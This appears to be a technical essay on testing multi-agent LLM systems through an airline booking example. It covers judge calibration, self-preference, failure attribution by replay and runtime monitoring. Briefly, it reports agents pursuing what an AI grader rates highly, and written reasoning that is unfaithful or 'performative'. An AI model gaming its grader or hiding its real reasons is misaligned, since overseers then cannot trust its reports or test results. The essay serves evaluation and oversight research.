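If people label 100 good and 100 bad runs, the airline's corrected rate is 90%, give or take 5.9 points. At a 10% failure rate, people would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen runs to find 100 bad ones. Taking the bad runs from the judge's rejections would be quicker, but it would make the judge look better than it is because the sample would leave out the failures that the judge accepted.

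The tester could also skip the judge and estimate the pass rate from 200 human labels. If 90% of 200 randomly chosen runs pass, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. This is smaller than the margin with the judge here, even though the judge assesses 1,000 runs.

Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad runs and can assess an unlimited number of them, then by their formula it must be right about 93% of the time to beat the same number of human labels when the true pass rate is 90%. When the true pass rate is 98%, it must be right about 98% of the time. They tested seven models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

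Using a judge can still save work if the tester reuses the labelled sample for many later tests, but this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing one sample between different models can make the worse one look better. Suppose a new version of the airline's network has a true pass rate of 85%, down from 90%, but writes so fluently that the judge now accepts 60% of its bad answers. The judge's pass rate is about 90%, which the old correction raises to 93%. Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data from a multiple-choice benchmark. It is safest to label new runs after any change that might affect how the answers read.

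### How accurate judges are on agent traces

A judge's accuracy seems to depend heavily on what it has to decide. Vaid's AI reviewer had to recognise one kind of cheating and rejected all but one of the cheats. Lin and colleagues' models had to look for many kinds of fault, and people confirmed only 57% of the cases they checked. Neither result is enough to correct a pass rate, because Vaid's doesn't show how often the reviewer rejected honest work, and Lin and colleagues' doesn't show how many faults the models missed. A correlation with human scores, like the one for Bloom's judge, doesn't show where to draw the line between pass and fail.

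A low share of confirmed faults also doesn't prove that a judge is poor. In the table above, 80 of the 125 rejected runs (64%) are real failures. If the network failed in only 1% of runs, the same judge would reject about 8 bad runs and 50 good ones, and people would confirm only 14% of its rejections. As a network improves, its developers should expect a larger share of false alarms.

The correction has more direct support, though from chat replies and not agent traces. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six models won on Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to detect the effect of most changes a developer would make to a network.

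### When the tester, judge and agent share a model

Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own work, a bias called *self-preference*. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models still favoured their own judgments, and those of related models, after researchers accounted for quality. This bias is a serious problem when a model judges an agent that runs on the same model.

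More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Upgrading the judge to a newer version of the same model is therefore not a reliable way to reduce self-preference.

Researchers disagree about why LLM judges prefer their own text. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports an early experiment with summaries in which GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* notes that the evidence linking recognition to preference is only correlational, and that a model may write in the style it considers good. If style is the cause, hiding who wrote an answer won't reduce the preference.

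A judge's preference for answers from its own model inflates the pass rate more when the network fails more often. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good answers, and self-preference raises the share of bad answers it accepts from 20% to 40%. At a true pass rate of 90%, the reported rate rises by 2 points, from 87.5% to 89.5%. At a true rate of 50%, it rises by 10 points, from 57.5% to 67.5%. Self-preference would therefore do the most harm early in development, when the network still fails often.

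Shared misunderstandings are probably a bigger danger than favouritism. Suppose the tester, agent and judge all use a model that wrongly interprets moving "forward" on a plane as moving to a higher row number. The tester writes a request to move forward from row 12 and expects row 13, the agent books row 13, and the judge approves it. Every run passes, so neither more runs nor a panel of judges on the same model would reveal the mistake. An exact check would also pass if the same model had written its condition.

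An agent may also learn to satisfy the judge instead of the customer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one observer's impression, but developers can cause the same problem with any model if they keep rewording prompts until the judge approves, because they may select prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. A second judge, used only before a release, would give a fairer result.

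### Separate models, narrow questions and calibration

People who use LLM judges reply that these problems are manageable. Their simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different company from the model being tested, since the studies of self-preference found that a model favours the output of related models as well as its own. This should reduce favouritism, but the two models can still misunderstand the same request. A tester can check for this by giving both models a set of known failures and counting how many both accept.

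The best evidence for narrow questions comes from *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026). Four models wrote texts to instructions that a program can check. When a draft broke an instruction, the model had to accept or reject an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it. The models showed little or no tendency to favor their own writing. Self-preference may therefore matter mainly where quality is a matter of opinion, though correcting a short text is much simpler than judging a trace.

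For the airline, "Did the agent ask for the confirmation number before it changed the seat?" leaves much less room for bias than "Was this good service?" Ordinary code can often answer part of such a narrow question. Here, code can use the trace to find when the seat tool ran, so the judge only has to decide whether an earlier message asked for the number.

Calibration, which means comparing the judge with human labels and adjusting for its errors, has the strongest mathematical support. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for reducing a judge's systematic biases, but warns that it may not protect groups that are missing from the calibration data. A larger sample doesn't necessarily fix this. If all the labelled conversations are in Standard American English, the correction could be wrong for customers who speak another dialect. If a model wrote all the requests, the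 sample will leave out anything customers ask that the model didn't generate. At least some of the labelled runs should therefore come from real customers.

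## Whether a failure can be traced to a black-box node

*Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail, which helps the developer decide what to change. Suppose the airline's triage agent passes on a short summary instead of the whole conversation. A customer asks for a window seat and refuses to pay extra. Triage's summary leaves out the refusal, and the seat-booking agent books a seat that costs $30. The developer could blame triage for the omission or the booking agent for charging without asking, and nobody can look inside either model to determine which was at fault.

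### Three kinds of opacity

Nobody can follow the model's computation in any LLM agent, not even the developer who wrote the agent's prompt. A tester can still change the input, rerun the agent and measure how the output changes. If the model's weights are public, the tester can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects particular information in the model's internal activations.

**The supplier withholds the prompt and logs.** The airline might rent its seat-booking agent from another company and see only the messages that go in and out. A tester can record those messages, send the same one many times, and replace the agent with a stub to test the rest of the network. The tester can't see whether the supplier changed the prompt yesterday or whether the agent remembers earlier tests. A contract could remove this kind of opacity by requiring the supplier to share the information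 it has.

**The agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.** Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it in the trace. If the booking agent writes that it chose seat 14A because the customer wanted a window, that could be true, or something else in the prompt could have led to the choice. The tester can test the stated reason as a hypothesis.

### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

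Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason relied on hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

Faithfulness varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although it used only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice benchmark. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. On other tasks it can be "performative", with the model still writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent's reasoning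 about a complicated refund is therefore probably better evidence than its one-line reason for a routing decision.

It is unclear whether larger models give more faithful explanations. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that larger models are less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports the opposite, and both cite the same 2023 experiments. A tester shouldn't assume that an upgrade will make an agent's explanations more reliable.

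Those experiments used four checks that a tester can borrow if the model's interface allows edits to its reasoning:

- Ask for the answer with no reasoning. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer doesn't change, the model was probably not relying on that part.
- Reword the reasoning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content didn't matter.

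*Position* (2026), a paper on consistency in language models, describes a check that needs access only to the input. The tester changes the factor that the model called decisive and sees whether its behaviour changes. If the booking agent says it refused a change because the flight leaves within two hours, the tester can repeat the request many times with a flight that leaves next week. If the agent refuses just as often, the departure time wasn't the reason. If it stops refusing, the time mattered, but a factor it never mentioned may have mattered too.

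### The decisive error and replay

Most research on failure attribution looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it may come well before the first visible symptom. If correcting step i means replacing it with a right action and letting the network carry on from there, the decisive step is

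i\* = min { i : the run succeeds after the correction of step i }.

Because agents vary from run to run, the tester has to compare pass rates. In the airline example, a replay test would go as follows:

1. Restore the conversation and the stored data to the point just before triage wrote its summary.
2. Insert a summary that includes the refusal to pay.
3. Let the real agents continue, and repeat this 20 times.
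4. Do the same 20 times with the original summary.

Suppose 17 of 20 runs pass with the corrected summary and 3 of 20 with the original. The correction raises the pass rate by 70 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 84, so the omission clearly contributed to the failure. To show that the summary was the earliest step that contributed, the tester would also have to try correcting the steps before it.

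The tester needs the runs with the original summary as a control, because some failed runs succeed when restarted even without a correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Canale and Soulis built a benchmark on this comparison. Small models worked as single agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, and the researchers collected 62 runs that failed consistently, with an average of 66 steps each. Thirteen larger models each read every failed run and proposed one replacement action. The program restored the earlier state, made the replacement and ran the original agent from there five times. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction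 for multiple comparisons. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it sent an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. Nine models rewrote the email. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none under the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which led to no successes, compared with three under the placebo.

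Two quite different corrections therefore seemed to help, but five continuations are too few to settle a single case. If a correction had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as five against one about 5% of the time, and as large as three against none about 17%.

A successful repair also doesn't prove that the replaced step was the original mistake, because a later action can make up for an earlier error. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6.1 Sol correct only the last step of each run, the success rate still rose by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 points when the model could choose which step to correct.

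Others have tried similar interventions in networks. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes DoVer, a tool that tests edits to messages or plans instead of relying on the log alone. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, which holds fixed the history before a decision, tries different messages from one agent and measures how they affect the team's result.

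### Whether the replay matches the original run

A replay is useful only if the tester has restored everything that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They restored each state in five copies and had a fixed program, rather than a language model, continue from there. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

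The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and the mismatch disappeared once the researchers saved that too. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence of a faithful replay, and a tester should compare at least some replays with the original run. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several earlier methods that rerun agents from an intermediate point, but none that reported how closely the replay matched the original run.

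Exact replay may be impossible with a model hosted by a provider. The tester then has to show that restored runs succeed about as often as live ones, which takes more runs.

Changing a message doesn't undo the effects it has already had. If the agent has already charged the customer $30, inserting a corrected summary after the charge leaves the wrong booking in place. The tester has to restart the run from a point before the charge or correct the stored data along with the message.

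The replacement should also keep the original sender's label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers gave models the same wrong claims, presented either as their own reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from another source.

### Finding the error by reading the log

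Replay needs a working copy of the network, so many researchers instead have a language model read the log and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The first benchmark for this, Who&When, appeared in May 2025 and contains 184 failures from 127 systems. The benchmark's paper tests three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until an error appears, and repeatedly halving it to locate the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

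Halving is fragile because one wrong judgement can't be corrected later. At each stage, the model decides which half of the remaining log contains the error and discards the other half. With 32 steps, this takes five judgements. If each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Finding the right step 80% of the time would require each judgement to be right about 96% of the time.

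A later paper, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It tested the same three methods with GPT-4o on a new benchmark, TraceElephant. Halving found the right step in 12.9% of failures, compared with 28.1% for reading the whole log.

The 2025 scores are now largely outdated. Two later papers reused the Who&When logs. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model draw a graph of how steps depend on one another and then estimate which correction would help most. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to attribute the failures.

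| Source and date | Logs and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, May 2025 | Best of three reading methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 220 failures, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| | The same failures, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| | Full traces and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | Short Who&When logs, average of six models | – | 44.8% |
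| | Long Who&When logs, average of six models | – | 20.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Short Who&When logs, best recent model | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| | Long Who&When logs, best recent model | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The short logs have about nine steps on average. The long ones have 29 or 52, depending on how the researchers count.

Newer models seem to have helped more than cleverer methods, at least on long logs. GPT-5, the best model in Wang and colleagues' test, found the right step in 24.1% of the long logs, while Claude Opus 4.8 with a plain prompt found it in 39.3% in Zheng and colleagues' test. But Zheng and colleagues' percentages suggest that they tested only 28 long logs. If so, 39.3% is 11 logs, with a 95% interval of 24% to 58%.

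Some of these scores also depend on having the correct answer to the task, which a developer may not have. Wang and colleagues' method uses it. When Chen and colleagues withheld it from the model, the model's step score on full traces fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

Several methods are described in terms of replay, although they don't rerun anything. Wang and colleagues have a model predict how a corrected run would have ended. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) likewise uses the log to infer which correction would have made the run succeed. These predictions are untested, so it would be sensible to use them to choose which steps to replay.

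A high score for identifying the failed step may not reflect a correct analysis of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail failures, because the agents in that set usually failed by leaving something out. Every method the paper tested scored far lower. Anyone who reports a step score should include the score of this simple rule for comparison.

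Training can make a model better at tracing failures. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures labelled through replay and planted faults. It beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Who&When Pro* offers 12,326 failures with known causes, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting one error. These labels are far more certain than labels based on a reader's judgement, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

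Zheng and colleagues also examined the internals of seven small open models. A probe trained on the activations of one of them, Qwen 7B, identified the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt on the same model. The researchers conclude that models often encode the right answer without giving it. Part of the gap may simply be because the probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model didn't.

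### When experts disagree about the step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is one right answer to what caused a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had helped cause each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, the experts disagreed because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One expected the agents to search the web first, while another was content for them to start with code.

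In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with one label per failure make models look worse than they are. That is probably true to some extent, but their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which invites more disagreement than asking for the single decisive step. Chen and colleagues' annotators chose one step under a shared definition and reached an agreement of 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect).

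Which agent gets the blame can depend on the definition used. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to the point at which it became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it through, they blame the checker. Under the definition based on the earliest useful correction, the blame falls on the agent that invented the fact. Scores on benchmarks with different definitions therefore don't measure quite the same skill.

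### What full traces add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. In the airline example, a log of outputs would include the booking agent's choice of seat but might not show whether the text that agent received included the customer's refusal.

With full traces, GPT-4o found the right step in 30.3% of failures, up from 17% with outputs only. The 76% improvement the paper reports is relative. The step score fell further without the inputs (to 19%) than without general information about the system (to 23%). The score for identifying the responsible agent changed less, perhaps because a reader can often guess the agent from its role.

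Errors near the start of a run can be hard to find even with full traces. In Magentic-One, a system where one agent directs several specialists, the model found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third.

Chen and colleagues recorded the inputs with a small program that sat between the agents and the model provider and logged every request and reply, without changing the agents' code. An airline could do the same for its own agents, but not for an agent that runs on a supplier's servers.

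### Monitoring a network in use

Monitoring tools look for failures while real customers are using the network. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three layers. The first logs each agent's start and finish, model calls and tool calls. The second is a small neural network that learns what normal runs look like and raises an alert when a run doesn't fit. It uses the meaning of the text and figures such as duration and token counts. In the third, one LLM agent classifies the problem and another looks for the agent that introduced it.

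This approach assumes that failures look unusual. If triage regularly drops customers' refusals to pay, the monitor will learn to treat those runs as normal. Solomon and colleagues also say that their system isn't designed mainly to detect missing or faulty checks of results, a common type of failure in Cemri and colleagues' list.

A model can be good at explaining failures but bad at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs in progress, with one chance to replace an irreversible action such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them. On the same failed runs, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when made afterwards and by 30.6 points when made live. It tended to step in early and have the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The best supervisor,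 Gemini 3.8 Flash, intervened in 2 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, while GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8.

### Whether opacity blocks testing or only diagnosis

Hodjat's comparison of agents with human staff implies that a developer can test a node without seeing inside it. Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that settings where only outputs are visible "offer limited practical value for guiding system fixes". The two positions are compatible, because Hodjat's is about testing whether a node works and Chen and colleagues' is about repairing it.

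A tester needs a node's inputs, its outputs and an oracle to measure its pass rate, and these are often enough to locate a fault as well. If the rented booking agent receives a complete summary and still charges the customer without approval in 12 of 20 runs, the fault lies with that agent or its tools, whatever its prompt contains. Comparing pass rates from different entry nodes can also narrow the search. The airline can then complain to the supplier, replace the agent or block unapproved charges in its own code.

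The test doesn't show why the agent fails, which limits what we can conclude about other requests. The agent might ignore refusals to pay in every conversation, or only when the summary is longer than a few lines. A developer with access to the prompt might find the cause quickly. A tester without that access has to look for it by varying one feature of the input at a time.

Withheld information can also make the tests themselves less reliable. If the agent remembers earlier sessions, its runs are not independent. If the supplier changes the model halfway through, the first ten runs and the last ten test different agents. A rented agent may itself be a network whose handoffs the tester can't list, so nobody outside the supplier can measure structural coverage.

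A model whose internals can't be read mostly makes failures harder to explain, and testers can work around this by repeating runs. The supplier's secrecy is a more serious problem for testing, because it can prevent testers from knowing whether two runs started from the same state.

### Failures with several causes

The search for one decisive error can mislead when several steps contribute. In the airline example, the customer would have been spared the charge if triage had mentioned the refusal or if the booking agent had asked before charging. These invented pass rates extend the earlier replay:

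| | Booking agent unchanged | Booking agent asks before charging |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 15% | 90% |
| Summary includes the refusal | 85% | 95% |

Either correction nearly solves the problem. The earliest-step rule assigns the failure to triage only because triage acted first. The developer would probably do better to change the booking agent, since asking customers before charging them also protects those whose wishes were lost in some other way.

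*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit between steps using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages each correction's effect over every possible order of the corrections. Correcting the summary adds 70 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 37.5. Changing the booking agent adds 75 or 10, for an average of 42.5. The two averages add up to the total improvement of 80 points. So far, the method has been validated only on synthetic examples.

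Correcting one step at a time can also miss the causes when a failure has more than one. If triage stores the wrong flight number and the booking agent also chooses a paid seat, correcting either mistake still leaves the customer with a bad booking. Both replay tests would show almost no effect, and a tester might wrongly clear both agents. The tester has to correct suspected steps together as well as separately. With five suspected steps, there are 32 combinations to test. Running each one 20 times takes 640 runs, which would cost about $19 at the three cents a run that Bhardwaj paid.

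When no single correction is enough to fix a failure, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the step whose correction helps most. In one of their logs, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the coordinator passed them on, and a third agent invented a solution from them. Wang and colleagues blame the third agent, but this is based on a model's estimate rather than a rerun. *ASCon* (2026) goes further and can attribute a failure to several agents, each with its own faulty steps.

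Sometimes no agent made a mistake, as with Reid and colleagues' stock and pricing agents. In the video-making application ShortsMaker, a setting caused the failure, so rewriting any one message would not have prevented it. The tester has to replay such runs with a different setting, goal or connection instead of asking which agent failed.

### What would settle a case

A developer who wants to trace failures reliably needs to arrange the following before one occurs:

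- the exact text that each agent received, including its prompt and any history the network added
- every tool call, with its arguments, result and status
- the model version and settings behind each reply
- a copy of the stored data before each handoff or irreversible action, including the state of any random number generator
- a way to restart the network from that copy with real payments and emails switched off

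With these, the developer can replay a suspected step, alone and with other steps, and compare it with a placebo. The first three are enough to form a good hypothesis but not to test it.

For a rented agent, the airline could ask the supplier for less: a fixed model version, a session that starts with empty memory, and a private log released only after a failure. The supplier could remove other customers' data before releasing the log and keep its prompt confidential. The fixed version and fresh session would let the airline show that the agent was at fault, and the supplier could use the log to find out why.
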